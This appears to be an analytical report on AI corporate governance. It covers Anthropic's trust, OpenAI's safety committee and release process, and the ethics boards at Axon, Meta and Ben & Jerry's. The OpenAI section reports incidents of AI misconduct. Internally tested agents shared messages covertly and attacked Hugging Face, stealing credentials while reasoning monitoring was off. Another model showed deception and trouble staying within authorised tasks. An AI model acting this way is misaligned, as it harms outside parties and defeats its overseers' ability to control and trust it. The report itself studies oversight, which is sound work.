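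Cuéllar's move also exposes a gap in the trustees' independence. The rule against owning Anthropic shares does not stop trustees from later taking jobs at the company. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's actions as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Regulators and auditors face the same problem, and often have to wait before joining a company they have supervised or audited.

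Only one of the original five trustees remains, and the group's expertise has changed considerably.

| Main background | Trustees in 2023 | Trustees in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Kanika Bahl | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) |
| AI safety research | Paul Christiano | None |
| Security and public policy | Jason Matheny | Richard Fontaine |
| Charity management | Zach Robinson | None |
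| Economics | None | Ben Bernanke |
| Physics | None | Christopher Stubbs |
| Empty seat | None | One |

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation with a long history in national security. Their successors include Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis; Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Stubbs, who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. None of the current trustees has made a career in AI safety research, even though Anthropic's November prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise.

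The only publicly known use of the trust's powers is electing directors. It has not announced the removal of a director or taken credit for delaying a model. This is weak evidence that the trust lacks influence, because trustees who persuaded Anthropic to run another month of tests would probably do it in a private meeting, and executives may change a plan because they expect the trustees to object. But a trust that never objected would look the same from outside. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, gives the trustees about two pages at the end for their own commentary. If they used that space to name the decisions they had questioned, outsiders would have some evidence to judge them by.

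### Too weak, too strong, or the wrong kind of check

The case that the trust is powerless rests mainly on the override. If founders and employees can take away the trust's right to elect directors, the trustees can prevail in a dispute with management only when management is willing to give way. Trustees who know this may avoid serious disagreements so that the trust survives.

The designers reply that trustees can be wrong too. Five people who choose their own successors could become careless or extreme, and without an override nobody could correct them. Morley and colleagues call the trust a "modest experiment", and in 2023 Anthropic said it was not yet ready to recommend the structure to others. The risk of bad trustees is a good argument for having some override, but a less convincing one for an override that depends on the founders, who have the most to gain from weakening the trust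 in a dispute. A court or another independent body could have had the power to remove bad trustees instead.

The override may also be less useful to the founders than it looks. To use it, they would have to ask thousands of employees to strip an independent trust of its powers during a dispute about safety. The vote would be hard to keep quiet at a listed company, and customers, regulators and staff would ask what the trustees had objected to. The trust could therefore have real influence over a decision that would look bad in public, but much less in a technical dispute that few outsiders could follow.

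Kahn reports the opposite complaint from some investors, that the trust and the founders' special share together leave public shareholders with little say over Anthropic's direction. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that holders of Class A shares will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. Limiting investors' control is one of the trust's safety purposes, but the trust has gained only part of the control investors lost, since most of the general votes have gone to the founders.

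Mowshowitz objects that the trust has come to look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The company has defended recent appointments on broader grounds. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help it anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Shah had earlier argued that the trust needed people who understood geopolitics, because AI was changing the balance of power between countries.

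These are reasonable qualifications for choosing directors, which is most of what the trustees do. A good trustee has to recognise people who will ask hard questions and resist pressure, and a former central banker may do that better than a computer scientist. Narasimhan's experience is also relevant, because a drug company has to show regulators that a product is safe before selling it.

The difficulty comes in judging whether a test result is alarming. Suppose Anthropic's engineers report that a new model sometimes hides its reasoning from its testers, and executives reply that the effect is small and the launch can go ahead. No current trustee has spent a career on such questions, and neither has any of the three directors known to hold the trust's seats. They could hire outside experts or ask Anthropic's safety staff, but they would first have to realise that the executives might be wrong.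 The founders, by contrast, include several leading AI researchers. The trust could narrow this gap by filling its vacant trustee seat with someone whose background is like Christiano's.

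## A committee that can halt a release: OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit has direct power over releases, which Anthropic's trust lacks. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board can order safety measures or halt a release. The main doubts are whether the committee would learn of a danger in time and whether its members are independent enough to act on it.

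OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it. That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee without Altman, with Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its new chair. Under the terms in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

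Three months later, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the plan, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and funded work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, pressed for a different structure. In October 2025 they let a revised restructuring go ahead in return for 20 commitments.

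### What the Foundation holds

Most of the detail is in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises very similar terms.

The Foundation controls the company through OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N stock or amend its governance guidelines. With some exceptions, it needs the same approval to create other shares that vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

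Other shareholders can still remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months and cannot choose the replacements. The Foundation held about 26 percent of the equity when the restructuring closed. If every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders need about 90 percent of the remaining votes. A director who annoys investors is therefore fairly safe for now, but would be less safe if new share issues shrank the Foundation's holding.

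That equity gives the Foundation a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees do not have. The stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025 and close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1 percent would cost the Foundation nearly $2 billion on paper, about twice the minimum it planned to spend in a year. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worry that this could bias the SSC towards speed.

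A rule in the company's charter is meant to counter such incentives. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. For example, if six more weeks of testing would cost $1 billion in sales, they could not weigh the loss to shareholders against the risk, as directors of other companies could.

The rule is looser than it sounds because the mission is broad. A director could argue for an earlier launch without mentioning shareholders, by saying that it would help millions of people or that the revenue would pay for safety research. OpenAI has also not publicly defined "safety and security issues". Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

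The Foundation has a right to use the company's advanced research, intellectual property, models and staff free of charge when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, this is stronger than the information right of Anthropic's trustees, because Anthropic can sometimes refuse their requests. But it is useful only if somebody at the Foundation has time to study what the company provides.

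### What the committee can review, require and stop

| The SSC may | Scope | What is unclear from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Safety and security processes for developing and deploying models, across OpenAI | How early in development it gets involved |
| Demand information | Reports from the company's leadership | Whether executives must report incidents without a request |
| Require safety measures | Anything up to and including halting the release of a model or system | Whether it can stop training |
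| Approve | Company actions relating to safety and security | Which actions count |

Both states' terms explicitly allow the committee to halt a model even if it meets the company's own thresholds. This matters because the company writes the thresholds and can relax the safeguards that go with them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on catastrophic risks, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The SSC could refuse to accept such a change.

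It is harder to establish what the committee must approve. The California memorandum provides for the committee to have an "effective approval right", to be set out in a contract between the Foundation and the company. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority is public. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before any material change to that authority.

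Most of the committee's information comes from the company. Executives brief it on safety tests for major releases. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and board committees, and receives everything the directors receive. But a problem that executives keep from the board may not reach the SSC either.

The committee seems to have less influence over OpenAI's safety standards than the company first described. In 2024 OpenAI said it would build a single safety framework and the SSC would approve it. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, proposed changes instead go to an internal advisory group and then to the company's leadership. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to comply with Californian and European law, staff present material updates to the SSC "for oversight". The unpublished contract may give the committee more authority.

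### Following a release through the company

The *Preparedness Framework* sets out how OpenAI decides whether to release a model that might be dangerous.

1. Staff run automated tests of the model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group.
2. The group decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability, or asks for deeper tests. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical one opens a new route.
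3. If the model has reached either level, staff report on the planned safeguards, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough.
4. The group makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a person he designates. That executive decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.
5. The SSC can see into the process, review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse the decision.

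The advisory group is not an independent check, because the company's leadership appoints its members and chair for short terms and can make decisions without it. The SSC is therefore the first body in the sequence that the chief executive does not appoint.

These steps followed one another quickly for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reports that the company had already paused some training for two weeks after a security incident and was still holding back its largest planned training run.

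OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical, the first to reach that level, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It launched Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying customers would follow within days.

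Neither the 18 August post nor *Path to Astra* mentions the SSC. Both describe the pauses and the safety judgment as the company's own. The committee may well have reviewed Astra in private, since Kolter has testified that it conducts a final review of models and sometimes asks for more data first. But OpenAI launched Astra two days after publishing its safety judgment, so if the committee received the full evidence at the same time as the public, it would have had only those two days to examine the most dangerous model the company had ever released.

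The committee could also learn of a danger too late if it arises before anyone proposes a release. The framework requires safeguards during development for Critical models, but OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that Astra reached it before the update, so OpenAI had to devise the safeguards as it went along. The SSC then had no published standard for judging them.

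Smaller updates are another weak point. The framework covers an incremental update only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly and significantly, and the advisory group decides unclear cases. If the group wrongly treats an update as minor, staff may write no reports for the SSC, which could still halt the release but might not know it had a reason to.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

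When the restructuring closed, the company's board had the same members as the Foundation's, except for Kolter, who sat only on the Foundation's. The table shows directors who were in place then or joined later. The committee's membership may have changed since 2024, when OpenAI named three of its members.

| Director | Foundation board | Company board | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair | Not on the September 2024 list |
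| Sam Altman | Yes | Yes | Not on the September 2024 list |
| Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | Named as members in 2024 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | Yes | Not on the September 2024 list |
| David Vélez, Robin Vince | Yes, since July 2026 | Yes, since July 2026 | No known role |
| Zico Kolter | Yes | Observer | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | Yes, since September 2026 | Non-voting observer | Member |

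With this much overlap, most of the Foundation's directors will already have taken part in any launch decision the company's board makes. The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem with annual training on the directors' separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to deliver. They also required a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but let that board decide who counts as independent. Vélez and Vince run companies that Not For Private Gain describes as significant OpenAI customers.

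The states also gave OpenAI a year to ensure that a second director, besides the SSC's chair, sat only on the Foundation's board. About seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

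Christiano brings the committee expertise that Anthropic's current trustees lack. He can also observe the company board's discussions without owing duties to the company's shareholders. If the other members are still those named in 2024, two of the five now sit only on the Foundation's board, up from one of four, and the majority still sit on both boards.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He called these estimates subjective and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. His appointment does not show that OpenAI's practices are safe, and he did not claim that it did. He joined six days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, so he had no vote on the committee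 when the model was released.

### The committee's record in 2026

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for information before its final review. He said it had met no pushback. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved, how long they were delayed or what worried the committee. A few days' wait for a missing report would be much weaker evidence of independence than a two-month delay over the chief executive's objection. The requests may also predate the restructuring.

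A more serious problem arose with models that OpenAI was training and testing internally. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from disclosures by OpenAI and others. From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were sharing messages on an improvised board. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

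About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests.

The SSC's power to halt a release was little use here, because the agents did the damage during internal testing. Its authority to review how OpenAI develops models was more relevant. The committee could have demanded stronger isolation or monitoring if someone had told it about the warnings in June and early July, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation. The company announced the later pauses in training as its own decisions, and there is no public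 evidence that the committee ordered them.

#### The preparedness team

OpenAI then reorganised the staff who assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and assigned the work to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered the report and added OpenAI's reply the next day. A spokesperson denied that the team no longer existed and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

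The two accounts agree that separate leaders handle separate risks, but disagree about whether the team still exists. Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture, while OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain does. This could make one executive a more important source of information for the SSC. One specialist might know that a model hides its actions and another that it is good at hacking, but the committee needs someone to tell it about both. OpenAI's promise to warn California about changes to the SSC's authority does not cover changes to the teams that inform the committee.

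#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Management appears to have made the year's best-known decision to hold back a model. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

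No public evidence shows that the SSC ordered the delay, requested it or had to overrule anyone. The delay cannot be one of the two in Kolter's testimony, which he gave more than four months earlier. Executives may have expected the committee to object, in which case its power would have mattered without being used. They may also have stopped because the tests were alarming, or because a deceptive product would have been bad for business. The decision shows that OpenAI's management was willing to postpone a launch, but it gives little evidence of what would happen if management and the committee disagreed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

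#### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, three safety researchers appealed to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's rules, which were still developing at the time. The letter gives only their side of the dispute.

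Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and believed he had their support. If so, OpenAI dismissed a safety employee while some of its overseers knew about at least part of his work. The letter does not name those board members or claim that the SSC approved the dismissals.

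The researchers asked OpenAI to bring in outside safety auditors as promised, keep its most advanced models monitorable and protect open discussion of safety. The SSC could probably act on the monitoring request by refusing to approve a model whose reasoning staff could not check. It has less obvious power over dismissals. But part-time directors cannot watch thousands of employees, so they depend on staff being willing to contradict an executive's briefing. If employees fear for their jobs, the committee may get a more reassuring picture even if nobody deliberately misleads it.

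No reply from the committee has become public. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards on site. Altman had promised embedded auditors on 12 September, before the dismissals, so the letter was probably not the reason. The assessors could give the SSC a valuable second source of evidence if they can bring it their findings without going through the executives whose work they are assessing.

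### An improvement on the original plan, or an illusion

Not For Private Gain opposed the December 2024 plan and still argues that the restructuring runs against OpenAI's charitable mission, but it called the final version a "substantial improvement". The original plan would have given the nonprofit no role in safety decisions. The final version let the nonprofit halt releases, appoint the company's directors and hold them to the mission on safety. It also gave the attorneys general specific commitments to monitor.

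The same campaigners consider the new structure weaker than the old one, which gave the nonprofit full management control of the business. The nonprofit also lost its special claim to govern AGI. In November 2025 the campaigners listed five signs that would show whether OpenAI took the new arrangement seriously. The results are mixed, based on their September 2026 review and Christiano's appointment a few days into that month.

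| Sign the campaigners looked for | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors who manage their two loyalties carefully | No public account of how they do it |
| A new, independent Foundation director with relevant expertise | Christiano |
| An independent chief executive for the Foundation | None appointed |
| Staff and experts for the SSC | No public evidence of dedicated staff |
| Greater openness | The document defining the SSC's powers still unpublished |

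The lack of staff may be the most important gap, because the Foundation could fix it without anyone's permission. It has hired people to run its grants and has the contractual right to borrow the company's employees. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed AI safety researchers, so his answer shouldn't be read as a full description of its role, but it suggests that he expected the safety expertise to stay in the company.

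Harsher critics think the nonprofit has control in name only. When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's subordination to the business "impermissible". He told the Associated Press that its control was illusory because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony partly counters this criticism, since the committee has had some effect if it twice requested a delay. But if OpenAI has agreed to every request, it is still unclear how it would respond to one it strongly opposed.

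Not For Private Gain describes how the Foundation's control over the company could become meaningless even if OpenAI followed every term. If most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, they could use their power over board appointments to keep themselves on the company's board. That power would then protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft and do little for the public. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk, so such rights would have had a commercial use as well as a charitable one.

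The SSC is harder to dismiss than the Foundation's general control, because its chair has no seat on the company's board and the committee has a specific power to stop a product. Critics would have much better evidence for or against the committee if OpenAI published the dates of and reasons for the two delays, and what the company changed before release. Christiano, who joined the committee, has asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and OpenAI could apply that standard to the SSC.

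## Outside review boards that own nothing

The committee that can halt a release at OpenAI belongs to the foundation that controls the company. Many outside boards have no controlling owner to back them, and they hold no shares, keys or technology themselves. Their authority comes from a charter, a contract or the company's goodwill. Axon's AI ethics board could only give advice. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, and the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a veto under a merger agreement.

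### Advice only: Axon's AI ethics board

Axon sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to police forces. Its AI Ethics Board consisted of a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials, according to The Markup (2023). The members spent more than a year studying a plan to mount Tasers on drones. In spring 2022 they voted on a narrow pilot of the plan, in which police would have used the drone only where it might avoid a shooting by an officer. They rejected it 8 to 4, according to a later statement that AI News quotes.

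A few weeks later, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones at likely targets of school and mass shootings and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. The Markup reported that the board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings. The board members had no way to enforce Axon's commitment to consult them, and the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) accuses Axon of bypassing it.

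Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. Most reports give the board 12 members, though Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives it 13. Axon said the same day that it was halting its plan for Taser drones. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the plan's announcement had been meant to start a conversation, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

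The resignations probably achieved more than the vote had, although Axon was also facing wider public criticism. But members can resign only once, and afterwards Axon had three or four advisers left from the original board and had promised only a pause. The Markup reported that by September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones. The purchase doesn't show that Axon revived the armed drone, but the people best placed to ask about it had already resigned.

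The board's advice had worked better on earlier questions. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine members who resigned credited the board with influencing some of Axon's decisions, including its choice not to equip its products with facial recognition. An advisory board is much more likely to persuade managers who are still undecided than a chief executive who has made up his mind.

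### Binding on single posts: Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back. The trust owns a company, Oversight Board LLC, which employs the staff and pays the members. Under the board's charter, the trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. Meta therefore can't cut off a member's pay over a ruling it dislikes. But Meta decides whether to add money to the trust when the current funds run out.

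Users can appeal to the Oversight Board, and Meta refers difficult cases to it. The board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of ruling, all binding on Meta. A standard decision follows a full review of whether Meta should have removed a post or left it up. A summary decision covers a post on which Meta reversed its decision after the board chose the case, and an expedited decision covers urgent situations. In one 2026 case, the board overturned Meta's decision about a video that a user had reported as AI-generated and sexualised.

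The board's policy recommendations do not bind Meta, which only has to reply within 60 days. Between 2020 and 2025 the board made more than 300 recommendations and Meta implemented about 75 percent of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Some had measurable effects. Instagram posts containing a slogan against Iran's supreme leader rose by 29 percent after a 2022 case about protests there, according to the board's own report, cited in mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025).

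A 75 percent success rate is impressive for advice, but it gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a major policy change. Meta also chooses which recommendations to refuse. If the 75 or so it refused were the most demanding, the board would have less influence than the figure suggests.

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on sensitive topics, citing excessive censorship. The Oversight Board criticised the changes, according to Ground News' *Meta Commits Additional Funding to Oversight Board Through 2028*, but it had no power to stop them. The changes also altered part of the standard the board applies, because it judges posts against Meta's own policies, as well as the company's values and human rights commitments.

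If Dunmore had a board like this, the board could order Dunmore to block a particular user's request for help with a virus, and Dunmore would have to obey. The board could not delay the March launch or stop Dunmore from loosening the rules that decide which requests are dangerous.

Meta has continued to fund the board despite the board's criticism. In May 2026 it committed enough money to keep the board going through 2028 and promised to continue referring cases, as the board's co-chair announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. But Social Media Today noted that the renewal "wasn't a given", and the sum appears to be small. Meta had agreed in 2024 to pay at least $30 million a year for three years. The board did not disclose the new amount, which MediaPost, citing Reuters, puts at $13 million. If that must cover all of 2028, it is less than half the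 earlier annual minimum, though the trust may have savings.

The board's remit may still grow. It planned to test a process in 2026 for reviewing Meta's decisions to remove or restrict whole accounts, which have long frustrated users.

### Binding by contract: Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave part of the ice cream maker's management to an independent board. The disputes have mostly been about politics, not safety, but the arrangement's 26-year history shows whether a contract can keep certain decisions away from a company's owner.

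Co-founder Ben Cohen filed the merger agreement in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022). The agreement set up a board of eleven: the chief executive, one director chosen by Unilever, two chosen by a firm called Meadowbrook Lane, and seven independent directors who would choose their own successors. The drafters described the board as "the custodians" of the brand's image and divided decisions as follows.

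| Decision | Who makes it under the 2000 agreement |
|---|---|
| Priorities of the social mission | The board has primary responsibility |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but a majority of the board can block anything it reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if it cannot agree with the board and the chief executive |
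| Appointing, paying and removing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of directors in good faith |
| Finance and operations | Unilever |
| Removing an independent director | Unilever, but only if a majority of the independent directors ask in writing |

The board could therefore veto a product or an advertisement, but the executive who carried out its wishes depended on Unilever for his job.

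The agreement was weaker on enforcement. When the sale was announced, Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. The contract itself limited this right to a few clauses, such as those on staff numbers, wages, operations in Vermont and a venture fund. Individual directors could also enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors. The contract gave no third party the right to enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand. That right belonged to Ben & Jerry's as a company, which Unilever owned.

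#### The dispute with Unilever

The arrangement seems to have worked reasonably well for about two decades. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) credits the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory and resisting cheaper ingredients. The independent directors filed the memorandum jointly with the charity that Ben & Jerry's has long funded, so it is one side's account of a lawsuit.

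In May 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever responded publicly that it had always accepted that such decisions were for the brand and its board, according to the brand's *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022). A year later Unilever arranged to sell the rights to the brand there to an Israeli businessman without the board's consent. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5 to 2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. The independent directors say in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) that Unilever froze their pay during the dispute.

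The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to make payments to human rights groups and Palestinian farmers. But the directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements that called for a ceasefire in Gaza. They later added that Unilever had stopped a post criticising Donald Trump and forced out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. According to their memorandum, a senior Unilever executive told Stever, "You need to fix your board." Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

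#### How Magnum replaced the directors

Unilever separated its ice cream business in December 2025, and Ben & Jerry's became part of The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within about ten days, Magnum introduced new rules on who could serve as an independent director, including a nine-year limit that counted past service. The limit forced out three directors, among them the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the other two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

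Magnum says the directors became ineligible and that its contractual rights allowed the change. The directors reply that disqualifying someone is the same as removing them, which requires a written request from their colleagues (ConfectioneryNews, *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle*, 2026). The contract gives the directors some support. It bars "ineligible" directors, but defines them as people who were on the board in 2000 and obstructed or disparaged the sale, and it sets no limit on length of service.

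Magnum accuses Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal, who has sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation, says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Whoever is right, only the other independent directors could start the process of removing a chair under the contract, so the design left an owner with a genuine complaint no neutral body to take it to.

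#### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He wrote that the contract gave a complete list of the board's powers, which "do not include the right to sue" in the company's name. He acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the contract gave the board, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

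The directors had argued that such a reading made their rights illusory. If only Unilever or the chief executive it appointed could sue for Ben & Jerry's, Unilever would answer for a breach only if it decided to sue itself. That is a serious objection to how the contract was written, but the judge had to rule on its actual terms. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims about missed payments under the settlement continue.

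Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. The new directors have experience in civil rights, environmental and social justice, economic equity and free speech, according to Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*. Cohen told VTDigger that the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments ensured the right governance under the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

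This argument is possible because the agreement requires the independent directors to choose their own successors but does not say what happens when none are left. The drafters did include a rule for that case, but it applied only during the few months of the takeover in 2000. Under that rule, the other directors would name three outsiders. The drafters apparently did not expect the permanent board to lose all its independent members at once.

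The foundation has fared worse. The company's yearly charitable contribution started at $1.1 million and rose with prices and sales, and the foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years. After the first ten years, however, the company could stop contributing if the foundation's activities ceased to be "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". Vermont Business Magazine reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) that the foundation has lost its funding and office and will suspend operations on 31 December 2026 unless it wins in court. Brady (2026) reports in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in early December.

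### Choices in designing an AI ethics board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five choices for an AI company setting up such a board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. The paper lists options for each and discusses how these affect the board's ability to reduce risk. The three older boards made very different choices.

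| | Axon | Meta | Ben & Jerry's |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the board could see | Projects that Axon brought to it | Users' appeals, cases from Meta and Meta's answers to questions | The company's business plan and board papers, though directors say managers' contact with them was restricted |
| Who paid for it | No independent funding known; members had other careers | Meta, through a trust | The company it oversaw |
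| What it could do when ignored | Resign and explain why | Criticise Meta in public | Sue, but only over some clauses |
| Result | Axon paused the drone | The 2025 policy changes stood | The owner replaced the independent directors |

Whether decisions should bind is the most contested of the five choices. Axon's experience supports binding decisions, since managers rejected the conclusion of a year's work within weeks. But a company that agrees to obey a board has a reason to give it only small questions. Meta's board, for example, can bind the company on a post but not on a policy. A board of part-time outsiders could also make a serious mistake that nobody has the power to correct. One compromise would be to let the board delay a product but not block it indefinitely. If a board could hold back Dunmore's launch for six weeks, and then had to publish its reasons, it would have enough time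 to get the monitor repaired.

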